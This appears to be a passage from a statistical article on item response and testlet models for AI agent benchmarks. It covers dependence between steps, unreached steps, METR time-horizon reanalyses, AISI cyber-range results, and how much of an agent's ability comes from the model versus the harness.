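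Ignoring dependence does little harm when γ varies little, or when a test has many passages with only a few questions each. The Educational Testing Service, which produced TOEFL, limited many of its tests to between four and six questions per passage and assumed independence. Wainer, Bradlow and Wang report in *Testlet Response Theory and Its Applications* that this was accurate enough for many of them. They also note that a rough test can be good enough for picking a few winners from a very large field. The US National Merit competition narrows about 1.5 million students to 1,500, and even a mediocre test will select exceptional people at that rate. Precision matters much more when deciding whether one test taker is above or below a fixed threshold, such as whether an agent is reliable enough to use.

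### From students to agents

The parts of a reading test correspond to the parts of an agent test as follows:

| Reading test | Agent test | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Agent, including its harness | θ |
| Question | Step | a and b |
| A student's effect for a passage | An agent's effect for a chained task | γ |
| No separate counterpart | An effect of one particular run | δ |

In the retailer's job, γ might be negative for a model whose training included a lot of spreadsheet work, because every step would be easier for it than its general ability suggests. This would be true every time it attempted the job. If the agent misreads the instructions in one run, all the steps of that run become harder, but the next run starts afresh. An effect of this kind needs its own term, so the log-odds of passing a step become

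a(θ − b − γ − δ),

where δ takes a new value in each run. A student normally reads a passage only once, so a school test can't distinguish a lasting knowledge of bees from a good morning. Both end up in γ.

The distinction between γ and δ matters when an agent has to succeed repeatedly. Suppose many agents of average ability attempt a task of five steps, each with a = 1 and b = −2, and a shared effect of either −1 or 1, with equal probability, applies to all five steps. The chance of passing all five is 78% when the effect is −1 and 21% when it is 1, or 50% on average. One run per agent would give this average whether the effect is γ or δ. If it is γ, it stays the same on a second attempt, and 33% of agents succeed both times. If it is δ, each run has an independent 50% chance of success, and only 25% of agents succeed both times. Retrying after a failure helps more if the effect is δ, because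 the chance of at least one success in two runs is 75%, compared with 66% if it is γ.

Repeated runs can separate γ from δ, but not γ from difficulty. If one agent fails a task in every run, the task may be hard for all agents or only for this one. Testers need results from several agents to tell which.

Educational researchers have built models with an extra level of this kind. Wang, Berger and Burdick (2013), in *Bayesian Analysis of Dynamic Item Response Models in Educational Testing*, studied 1,983 Mississippi students who took computerized reading tests over two years, sometimes several on the same day. Their model has one effect for each test, because all the questions in a test concern the same article, and another for each day, because a student who is ill or upset may do worse on everything that day. The day effect is temporary, like δ, but it covers several articles, whereas δ covers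 one attempt at one task. Students usually read a new article for each test, so these data also lack the repeated attempts at the same material that agent tests can provide.

The number of test takers is a harder problem. Luo's smallest simulated sample had 500, and some estimation methods still had trouble converging when the sample and the variance of γ were both small. A comparison of agents may include only a dozen, which gives the correlation behind Q3 a standard error of about 0.33, so even a strong dependence could go unnoticed. Fox, Wenzel and Klotzke, in *The Bayesian Covariance Structure Model for Testlets*, list the need for enough test takers and enough questions per testlet among the general weaknesses of testlet models.

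They also point out that the variance of γ can represent only positive dependence, since a shared effect always pushes a test taker's results in the same direction. The model therefore can't describe an agent whose careful early work uses up the budget for later steps. The order of the steps also has no role in the model. If we swapped the results for the clean table and the stock order, along with their difficulties and discriminations, the testlet model would fit equally well.

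## Steps that depend on earlier steps, and steps never reached

A testlet effect makes all the steps of a task easier or harder together. In a chained task, earlier steps can also affect later ones. Duplicates in the retailer's table can spoil the forecast, but a bad forecast doesn't change the table. A run that fails early may never reach the later steps, in which case it gives no direct evidence about them.

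### Shared causes and direct influence

In a 2008 paper in the Journal of Applied Measurement, Ida Marais and David Andrich distinguished two sources of local dependence. In trait dependence, a group of questions draws on something besides the main ability, such as interest in the topic of a passage. The testlet effect describes this well. In response dependence, the answer to one question changes the chance of getting a later one right, for example because students need the result of part (a) to do part (b).

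Han (2022), in *The effectiveness of weighted least squares means and variance adjusted*, gives Marais and Andrich's equations for response dependence, which treat it as a shift in difficulty. The log-odds of passing step j are

θ − b_j + d if the agent passed the step before, and
θ − b_j − d if it failed.

If the agent's ability equals the step's difficulty and d is 1, the agent passes 73% of the time after a success and 27% of the time after a failure. Andrich and Kreiner, in *Quantifying Response Dependence Between Two Dichotomous Items Using the Rasch Model*, show how to estimate the shift d from data. They consider d easier to interpret than other measures of dependence because it's on the same scale as difficulty.

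Results on two steps can't show which kind of dependence is present. Suppose an agent attempts a two-step task 100 times and continues to the second step even when it fails the first.

| | Passed step 2 | Failed step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed step 1 | 53 | 17 |
| Failed step 1 | 17 | 13 |

A shared cause could produce exactly this table if the agent misreads the instructions in half its runs, and passes each step 50% of the time in those runs and 90% of the time in the others. Step 1 directly influencing step 2 could also produce it, if the agent passes step 1 in 70% of runs, then passes step 2 in 76% of the runs where step 1 succeeded and 57% of the runs where it failed. Running the same test more often wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same four numbers. *On the Modeling of Local Dependence* (Noventa, Spoto and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 proof of principle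 for the general problem, which showed that models with additional abilities can be empirically indistinguishable from models with one ability and dependent answers.

A third step can help distinguish a shared cause from dependence on the previous step. With the shared cause, an agent that has passed step 2 has an 81% chance of passing an equally hard step 3 if it also passed step 1, but only a 61% chance if it failed step 1, because the early failure is still a sign of a misreading. If each step depends only on the one before it, the result of step 1 doesn't change the chance of passing step 3 once we know the result of step 2. The comparison is less clear when step 1 affects step 3 directly, as it would if the stock order used the table as well as the forecast.

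Testers could also correct a faulty table mid-run, without restarting the agent, and see whether the forecast improves. The success rate on the forecast should rise from 57% to 76% if the table was causing the failures, and stay at 57% if the agent had misread its instructions. Jin and colleagues did something similar when they retried failed bug fixes from a correct state, but a fresh attempt also gives the agent another chance to read the instructions properly.

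### What goes wrong when a model ignores direction

Common checks of a model's fit can miss response dependence. Han simulated tests of 30 and 60 questions in groups of five, fitted the Rasch model, and looked at three measures of overall fit. Two almost always fell short of the usual standard for a good fit when there was moderate trait dependence. But with response dependence, the same two showed a perfect fit in every condition except the one with the strongest dependence and the fewest test takers. A tester relying on them could conclude that the steps of a task are independent when each one affects the next.

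Adding a testlet effect doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Modeling Directional Testlet Effects on Multiple Open‐Ended Questions*, Jin and Siu (2025) simulated tests in which earlier answers raised or lowered the scores on later ones. The usual remedy, a model with extra shared factors, did not describe this influence adequately. Ignoring the influence made the test look more reliable than it was when earlier answers raised later scores, and less reliable when they lowered them. Both kinds of influence occurred in a real history exam.

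The opposite mistake is also possible. When Jin and Siu fitted their directional model to data that contained only shared factors, the estimates showed earlier answers positively influencing later ones, although there was no such influence. The directional model fitted these data no better than the shared-factor model did, but a tester would have to fit both models to see that warning.

### Models for steps in order

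An antedependence model lets each value in a sequence depend on the values just before it, with a strength that can change along the way. *Bayesian Modeling of Local Item Dependence in IRT Testlet Data* (2026) proposes such models for testlets. A simple version for agents replaces the single run effect δ with a separate effect for each step:

δ_j = φ_j δ_(j−1) + ε_j.

The log-odds of passing step j are then a_j(θ − b_j − γ − δ_j), where δ_j is the share φ_j of the previous step's effect that carries over, plus any new disturbance ε_j at step j. If φ is 0.5 throughout, a problem that makes step 1 harder by one unit makes step 2 harder by half a unit and step 3 by a quarter. If φ is 1 and nothing new happens after the first step, every step has the same δ, as in the earlier model. A negative φ can describe steps that compete for a fixed budget.

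With this model, we can distinguish a problem that fades from one that affects the whole run equally, because a fading problem makes neighbouring steps more strongly correlated than distant ones. We can't determine how the problem carries over, because a flaw in the table and a misunderstanding that the agent gradually corrects could give the same values of φ. A sequence of this type also has the same form in reverse, so we know the direction of influence only from the order of the steps, not from the correlations.

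A sequential model describes each step only for the runs that reach it:

log-odds of passing step j, once reached = a_j(θ − b_j).

These are the conditional step rates from the chain rule, expressed in terms of ability and difficulty. In the retailer's job they are 80%, 75% and 75%. If the agent has θ = 0 and every a is 1, the difficulties are −1.39, −1.10 and −1.10. An agent one unit more able would pass the three steps 92%, 89% and 89% of the time, and its full success rate would be 73% instead of 45%.

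The sequential model can distinguish hard steps from steps that agents rarely reach. If a run ends at its first failure, the model can also use the number of steps completed without losing information about individual steps. A score of two out of three means that the agent passed steps 1 and 2 and failed step 3, whereas the same score on a reading passage doesn't show which question was missed.

Response dependence can't be measured if runs end at the first failure. Every run that attempts the forecast has a table that passed its check, so the data show only how hard the forecast is after a success, b − d. A hard forecast with a large d can produce the same results as an easier one with a small d. More runs don't help, because for one agent on one task they provide only one conditional success rate per step. The sequential model already uses all of these rates, so none is left to estimate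 d.

The model also requires the steps to be real prerequisites. In an example from Noventa and colleagues, a pupil who can add fractions must be able to add whole numbers, so a pupil who gets 1/2 + 1/3 right but 2 + 3 wrong must have made a slip or a lucky guess. An agent that passes a later milestone without passing an earlier one may instead have found another route, in which case the sequential model is wrong for the task.

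### Unreached steps

Suppose the shared misreading was the true explanation, and the 100 runs in the table above had stopped at their first failure. Then 70 runs would have reached step 2 and 53 would have passed it. If all 100 had continued to step 2, 70 would have passed it.

Scoring the 30 unreached steps as failures gives a success rate of 53% on step 2. This is lower than the rate we would see if every run reached step 2, because it counts failures at step 1 as failures at step 2. Leaving the unreached steps out gives 53/70, or 76%, which is too high because runs with a misreading are underrepresented. They make up half of all runs but only 36% of those that reach step 2, since many of them fail at step 1. The 53% is still the correct full success rate, and the 76% is the correct conditional step rate.

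School tests have a similar problem when students run out of time. *A Doubly Latent Space Joint Model for Local Item and Person Dependence* (2016) points out that a student who doesn't reach one question doesn't reach the later ones either, so the missing answers depend on one another. Item response trees handle this by splitting an outcome into a series of branches, each with its own probability, such as whether the student reached the question and whether the answer was right. Slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, *Item Response Tree IRTree Models* (2025), list a 2017 paper by Debeer, Janssen and De Boeck that uses these trees for skipped and unreached questions.

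For agents, a tree could separate runs that failed a step from runs that used up their budget. A slow agent and an inaccurate one may both fail to complete the last step, but a larger budget is more likely to help the slow one.

### When poor reuse was really a failure to arrive

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much unreached steps can distort a conclusion about an agent's ability. Its main task was meant to test whether agents can retain an earlier result and reuse it. In a simulated computer network, an agent had to find a value generated for that run, complete 2, 8 or 20 other actions, and then use the value again.

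Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the task in 5 of 15 runs, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro completed it in all 15. Nine of Flash's ten failures came before it had found the value it needed to reuse, so they don't show that it is bad at reusing earlier results. It found the value in six runs and succeeded in five of them. Its success rate at reuse is 33% if unreached steps count as failures and 83% if they are left out. The second figure is based on only six runs, though, and its 95% interval is 36% to almost 100%.

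Shao and colleagues then ran a larger experiment on the version with eight intermediate actions. They ran Flash three times in each of 92 generated environments, once with a hint about the suspected obstacle, once with an uninformative message of the same length, and once with no message. The hint did not reveal the value or anything about the later steps. In the 87 environments with valid results for both messages, Flash found the value in 95.4% of runs with the hint and 65.5% with the uninformative message. The hint also raised full success from 64.4% to 94.3%, so finding the value had been the main difficulty.

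The experiment also helps check whether only the stronger runs had been reaching the later steps. If so, the extra runs that found the value because of the hint should have done worse afterwards, but they did not. Of the runs that found the value, 86 of 88 went on to succeed with the hint and 56 of 57 with the uninformative message. In this task, leaving out the unreached steps gave a fair picture of how Flash performed on later steps.

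The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash had almost the opposite problem. With the uninformative message, it found the value in 90 of 91 runs. The hint made it less likely to find the value, for reasons the study did not establish. Across all three conditions, only 36.1% of the runs that found the value succeeded. This does not establish that the model is bad at reuse, because those runs also had to complete eight intermediate actions and the final steps, and some may have failed before they needed the value again. A conditional rate measures a single ability only if the agent needs no other ability between the starting point and the result.

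In two of the study's smaller tests, some or all runs never reached the step being tested. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash reused a secret successfully in four of five short runs but only two of five long ones. It found the secret in all five long runs, but in three it failed to find the route to the place where it needed the secret. It reused the secret correctly in the other two, so the lower success rate is not evidence of forgetting. Another test was designed to compare what agents do when a retry gives a second unclear result. None of the 20 runs got that far, because the agents switched to a different approach after the first unclear result, so the runs provide no evidence about the intended comparison, however we score them.

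### Three completions in ten runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to take over. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

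Ten runs averaging 22 steps make 220 steps in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of these, so the seven unfinished runs completed 124 steps, or about 18 each.

We can compare this with a constant conditional step rate r. If 30% of runs complete all 32 steps, then r^32 = 0.30 and r is 0.963. A run completes at least k steps with probability r^k, so the average number of steps completed is

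r + r² + … + r^32 = r(1 − r^32)/(1 − r) ≈ 18.

This average of 18 steps covers all runs, including the complete ones, and is four steps lower than the 22 that AISI observed. The same rate predicts that unfinished runs stop after about 12 steps on average. The unfinished runs got further than a constant rate would suggest, which would happen if the hardest steps came later in the range.

Ten runs are too few to be confident of this. If the rate really were 0.963 at every step, seven unfinished runs would pass at least 124 steps in total about 6% of the time. A slightly higher constant rate also fits the results better. If each unfinished run ended by failing one step, the model passed 220 of the 227 steps it attempted, or 96.9%. At that rate, 37% of runs would be expected to finish and the average run to pass 20 steps, both fairly close to the results.

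The published averages are also compatible with very different patterns of failure:

| Where the seven unfinished runs might have stopped | Average over all ten runs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| All after 18 steps | 22.2 | One step stops 70% of runs, and the model always passes the others |
| Four after 8 steps, three after 31 | 22.1 | An early step stops four runs, and the last step stops half of the remaining six |
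| One each after 6, 10, 14, 18, 22, 25 and 29 | 22.0 | Seven different steps each stop one run |

Solving one problem could raise full success from 30% to 100% if the first pattern were correct, but solving any one problem would help much less if the third were.

AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and the model was still making progress as it approached the limit. A run that stopped after 25 steps may therefore have run out of tokens rather than failed. Such a limit tends to stop runs late, so it could explain the high average even if no later step was especially hard.

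The full success rate is also uncertain, since three successes in ten independent runs are compatible with a true rate between 7% and 65%. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally capable, a difference at least this large would occur 37% of the time. The newer version probably was better, since it also completed a second range that the April version had never finished, but the scores on "The Last Ones" alone aren't enough to show this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts according to the AISI post, and in 2 of 10 according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. With so few runs, this discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion.

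The second range, "Cooling Tower", is another case of unreached steps. It tests attacks on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was weak at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections before reaching the operational technology steps. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

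By December, newer models had surpassed these results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to success. The two models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. They also found routes that AISI had not intended, so a fixed list of steps would not have described their progress well. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but a setup error gave it a head start. If the runs were independent, this result would support a success rate of at least 78% from that starting point, but it can't show how often the model would have succeeded without the head start.

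## Applying cluster models to agent benchmark results

Several researchers have used item response models to reanalyse METR's time-horizon data. The data contain groups of similar tasks and repeated runs of the same task, and a good model has to allow for both. The data don't record individual steps.

### How METR fits its curves

Before its November 2026 update, METR used a suite of 228 tasks in 79 families, with between one and 20 similar tasks in each. For 71% of the tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded. For the rest it is an estimate. METR's curve, written in log-odds, is

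log(P/(1 − P)) = β(log h − log t).

METR's curve has the same form as the basic item response model, a(θ − b), with the steepness β as discrimination, the logarithm of the 50% horizon h as ability and the logarithm of human time t as difficulty. Because METR uses human time as the measure of difficulty, it doesn't estimate each task's difficulty from the agents' results, and the curve predicts the same success rate for all tasks with the same human time.

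Item response models usually give each question its own steepness, but METR gives one to each agent. In METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices, the statistician Alexander Barry found that a single steepness, β, for all agents predicted results on unseen task families better than separate values did. With a shared β, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon, 4^(−1/β), for every agent. METR's data therefore provide little evidence that one agent is more reliable than another with the same 50% horizon.

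To stop large families from dominating the fit, METR gives each task a weight of 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. Sixteen related tasks get a weight of 1/4 each, so together they count as four unrelated tasks. Under the design effect formula, sixteen results with correlation ρ are equivalent to 16/(1 + 15ρ) independent ones, so counting them as four implies a ρ of 0.2. Counting a family of four as two implies a ρ of 0.33. There is no obvious reason why tasks in smaller families should be more alike, so the weights are best seen as a rule of thumb. Barry found that removing them changes horizons by less than 10%.

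METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole task families, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task. The intervals are wide because they allow for a different choice of families. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, writes in METR's note on the measure's limits that he doesn't know whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

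### A model with family effects and correlated runs

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the weights with a model that estimates the dependence from METR's results for 26 agents. In the notation used above for reading tests, the log-odds that agent j succeeds at task i are

a(θ_j − b_i),

with the same a for every agent and task. The difficulty b_i has three parts:

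b_i = f(log t_i) + ξ_F + ε_i.

- f(log t_i) is the average difficulty of tasks with human time t_i. The function f can bend, but it never falls as tasks get longer.
- ξ_F is the family effect, or how much harder or easier the tasks in family F are than their human times suggest.
- ε_i is the remaining difference between this task and others of the same length in its family.

Suppose a is 1, and an agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks of average difficulty. A family of network-debugging tasks is one unit harder than its human times suggest, but one of its one-hour tasks is half a unit easier than the others because it has a clear error message. The agent's log-odds of success on this task are −0.5, so it should succeed 38% of the time.

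An agent may still do better or worse on a particular task than its ability and the task's difficulty predict, perhaps because its training covered the software library the task needs. Nguyen and Fithian allow for this with a beta-binomial model, in which each agent has its own success rate on each task. They estimate a single correlation ρ between runs, shared by all agents. Barry had tried a similar model but fixed the correlation at 0.1 in advance.

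The data clearly contradict independence between runs. If every run were independent and had the success rate predicted from the task's human time, an agent's runs of a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time, but they did so 83% of the time. Even 60% is high, because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given agent. Six independent runs all have the same result 94% of the time if the success rate is 99%, but only 3% if it is 50%.

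Part of the gap between 60% and 83% comes from ξ and ε rather than ρ. The 60% prediction ignores differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, and these differences, like ρ, make unanimous results more common.

### How a family effect differs from a testlet effect

A family effect is a property of the tasks and is the same for every agent, whereas a testlet effect is specific to one test taker and one group of questions. Suppose two equally able agents attempt a family of spreadsheet tasks and a family of web tasks that all take humans the same time. If the spreadsheet tasks are one unit easier than expected and the web tasks one unit harder, both agents might succeed 73% of the time on spreadsheets and 27% on the web. With testlet effects, one agent could have these success rates and the other the reverse. Nguyen and Fithian's model can describe agents that find the same families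 hard, but not agents with opposite strengths.

The correlation ρ in their model is the closest counterpart of the testlet effect γ. It covers an agent's lasting strengths and weaknesses on individual tasks, but the model draws these separately for each task, so an agent's unexpected success on one spreadsheet task doesn't raise its predicted success on the next.

METR's results probably contain a testlet effect. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the whole suite, but only 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR had made public. Barry traced almost all of the difference to RE-Bench, a group of five optimisation tasks in machine-learning research. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of the time.

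Training on the public tasks could have caused Opus 4.6's large gain on a few tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Opus 4.6 also did well on other optimisation work. A family effect can't explain a large gain by one agent, because it would make the tasks easier for every agent. A model with testlet effects could treat the gain as a strength specific to those tasks. METR's curve has no such term, so the gain on those few tasks raised Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon by about two thirds.

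Adding a term γ_jF for each agent and family would turn Nguyen and Fithian's model into a testlet model with a family effect. Families with a single task would not help estimate this effect, because an agent's strength on the family could not be distinguished from its strength on that task.

### What the better predictions show

To test their model, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. They compared their model with Barry's version of METR's curve, in which all agents share one steepness, and scored both on twelve measures. Some measures score the horizons directly. For the 80% horizon, the penalty is about 0.8 points for a failure on a task shorter than the estimated horizon and about 0.2 for a success on a longer task. Their model did better on all twelve measures, though these overlap because they combine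 four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks.

Most of the gain comes from the bend in f. A simpler model, with the bend but no family effect or correlation between runs, also beat METR's curve on all twelve measures. These measures test only the predicted success rates at each task length, so they can't show whether the model correctly describes the dependence between tasks or runs. The strongest evidence for dependence is still the share of unanimous results.

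The gain is also concentrated in agents of roughly GPT-4's generation, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest agents, all three models give almost the same curves.

These older agents benefit most because difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found this roughly true outside this range, but not within it.

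Suppose difficulty rises by only 0.2 units between 3 and 30 minutes, but by a full unit between 30 minutes and 5 hours. An agent with a 3-minute horizon would need to gain 0.2 units of ability to reach a 30-minute horizon. If a is 1, that gain would raise its success rate on a task it completes half the time from 50% to 55%. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours would take a gain of one unit, which would raise such a rate from 50% to 73%. Both are tenfold increases in the horizon and look the same on METR's chart.

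METR's figures may nevertheless be good measures of ability. Rescaled abilities from Nguyen and Fithian's model almost exactly matched METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons from the same model did. The straight line distorts the conversion from ability to human time within the flat range, but each agent's ability depends on its results on all tasks.

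The flat range may be specific to this suite, and a different collection of tasks could have its flat range elsewhere. According to METR's note on modelling choices, tasks vary in topic and messiness, and the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length strongly affect the results.

### A typical task or a random one

Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so an 80% horizon can mean two things. It can be the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a random task of that length. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, calls these the typical and marginal horizons, respectively.

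In the following example, an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a steepness of 1. At every length, half the tasks are two units easier than average and half are two units harder.

| Task length | Average difficulty | Easier half | Harder half | Random task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 97% | 35% | 66% |
| 10 minutes | 92% | 99% | 62% | 80% |

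Among two-hour tasks, the easier and harder ones cancel out in the average success rate. Among 30-minute tasks, the easier ones can't raise the average much because success can't exceed 100%, but the harder ones still lower it a lot. The 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes for a task of average difficulty and about 10 minutes for a task chosen at random.

Moss fitted an item response model to METR's results and found a much larger gap. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one, while METR's figure was about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons describe typical tasks and are about ten times too long for random ones. The horizon for a random task is more useful to someone who knows only how long a task would take a person.

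Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition. When METR fits its curve, the results near one hour include every run of every task of about that length, whether easy or hard. In the example, METR would see a 66% success rate on 30-minute tasks and fit a shallower curve to match it. Barry agreed and added that a model needs an averaging step only if it has a separate term for differences in difficulty. Moss withdrew the claim that METR computes the typical horizon, but doubted that METR's curve matches the random-task horizon either.

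Kwa and Barry have the stronger argument, because a curve fitted to all results at a given length estimates average success at that length. The curve can still have the wrong shape, but other evidence suggests that this doesn't cause a tenfold error. Barry compared METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 with many alternatives, including simple averages of success rates on tasks of similar length. The resulting 80% horizons varied by a factor of about two. Nguyen and Fithian's model also averages over differences in difficulty, and for the strongest agents it agrees closely with the simpler curve.

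The size of the real differences in difficulty remains in dispute. For the most capable agent in Moss's main analysis at the time, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's 80% horizon for a random task was about 5 minutes, while METR's was 42 minutes. Barry's Bayesian model gave recent agents 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, although he attributed part of the increase to how he selected the data.

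Barry suspects that errors in the human times explain the disagreement. If a two-hour task is estimated at ten minutes, agents will often fail it, and Moss's model will treat it as an unusually hard ten-minute task, which lowers the 80% horizon. Barry estimated the differences in difficulty only from tasks that people had completed. Moss accepted that the human times need a model of their own, but argued that one published average per task gives little information about the errors in those times, so any estimate of the 80% horizon would depend heavily on prior assumptions.

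### METR's horizons up to November 2026

By early 2026, the best agents were succeeding on most of METR's longest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit was high because METR had few long tasks that the agent reliably failed. Barry noted in his reply to Moss that people had been timed on only about five of the 30 longest tasks.

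In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release and could not put an upper limit on its capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It is similarly hard to put an upper limit on an agent's ability with an item response model when the agent passes nearly every task, because the results rule out low ability but not high ability.

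Kinniment and colleagues extended the suite in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, later reported that agents such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months. The original suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so these results depend on task lengths for which nobody had previously checked how difficulty rises with human time. Nguyen and Fithian warn that another flat or steep range could appear among longer tasks.

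Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data to allow for these errors, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. If all human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would change only if the errors grew or shrank with task length, for example because METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

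A stable doubling time doesn't establish how progress will continue. Moss found that constant and accelerating growth fitted METR's earlier results about equally well. The average date for reaching a one-month horizon was September 2028 with constant growth and November 2027 with accelerating growth.

Agents are weaker on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's earlier work found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software and research. A statistical model that gives each agent a single ability can describe such differences only if they follow the same pattern in every agent, because it can then treat some kinds of task as harder.

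### Few agents and many tasks

Agent benchmarks usually have many more tasks than agents, unlike school tests, which typically have many more test takers than questions. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) cites work by Jiang and colleagues showing that estimates of question characteristics are poor with 30 test takers. Nguyen and Fithian had only 26 agents for their 228 tasks.

With so few agents, testers can't estimate much about each task separately. If 26 equally able agents each attempt a task once, with a success rate of 50% and a = 1, the information about its difficulty is 26 × 0.25 = 6.5. That gives a standard error of 0.39, so the 95% interval is about 1.5 units wide. The estimate is worse for tasks that most agents always pass or always fail. In Bulut's data from SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, 27 of the 500 tasks were not solved by any agent, so testers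 can tell that these tasks are very hard but can't estimate how hard.

Nguyen and Fithian reduce the problem by giving all tasks the same discrimination and predicting difficulty from human completion time. A task with few informative results then gets a difficulty estimate close to the average for tasks of its length. The method works only as well as completion time predicts difficulty, and it predicts difficulty poorly for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

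A simpler model can rank agents accurately even if it describes individual tasks badly. Bulut found that a model with a separate discrimination for each task fitted the SWE-bench results better than a simpler one, but the two models' estimates of agent ability had a correlation of 0.995.

A large set of tasks with known difficulties also makes short tests possible. Bulut simulated adaptive tests that chose each task to match the agent's estimated ability. After 25 tasks, the predicted score on all 500 was off by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 7.0 points for the plain success rate on 25 random tasks. Most of the reduction in test length depends on earlier agents having attempted the full benchmark.

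### Agents that share a model or a harness

The number of agents can also overstate how much independent evidence there is. In Barry's March analysis, 19 of the 20 agents used a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. On public leaderboards, many agents combine the same model with different harnesses, which Bulut calls scaffolds.

Bulut splits an agent's ability into three parts:

θ = model effect + harness effect + pair effect.

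The pair effect covers anything about a particular combination of model and harness that the two don't explain separately. Bulut fitted this breakdown to leaderboard entries from SWE-bench Verified and from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks done in a computer terminal. The table gives each part's share of the variance in ability.

| Entries | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
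| SWE-bench Verified, 35 with overlapping models and harnesses | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 with overlapping models and harnesses | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The 38% share for harnesses is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models on SWE-bench Verified appear in only one harness. When one of these models scores well, the model or the harness could be responsible, and the split between them depends largely on the statistical model's assumptions. The 35 overlapping entries avoid this problem, since every model appears in at least two harnesses and every harness has at least two models. But with so few entries, the harness share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Terminal-Bench has more overlap, and the range for all its entries is narrower, at 4% to 14%.

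Researchers disagree about whether the pair effect matters. Bulut started from *Agent Psychometrics* (2026), in which Ge and colleagues add a model ability and a harness ability to predict results for untested combinations. They reported that this works without a pair effect. Liu and colleagues, whom Bulut also cites, found that the best harness for one model is often not the best for another. Bulut's data support a small pair effect. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in a harness from the company EPAM, but GPT-4o solved only 26% of tasks in that harness, compared with 38% to 39% in two others.

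The pair effect may include differences between software versions, different limits on attempts and run-to-run noise, as well as any mismatch between model and harness. Faulty records can also inflate it. Two SWE-bench entries had files that wrongly marked most or all tasks as failed, and including them would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67.

Bulut's model predicted success rates for new combinations of AI model and harness, where each had appeared in its data but not together. These predictions were off by an average of 7.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench. Averaging the same AI model's results in other harnesses gave errors of 7.2 and 4.9 points, so accounting for the harness helped little on either benchmark. An error of four to seven points may be acceptable for choosing which agents to test, but not for showing that an agent succeeds 98%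 of the time.

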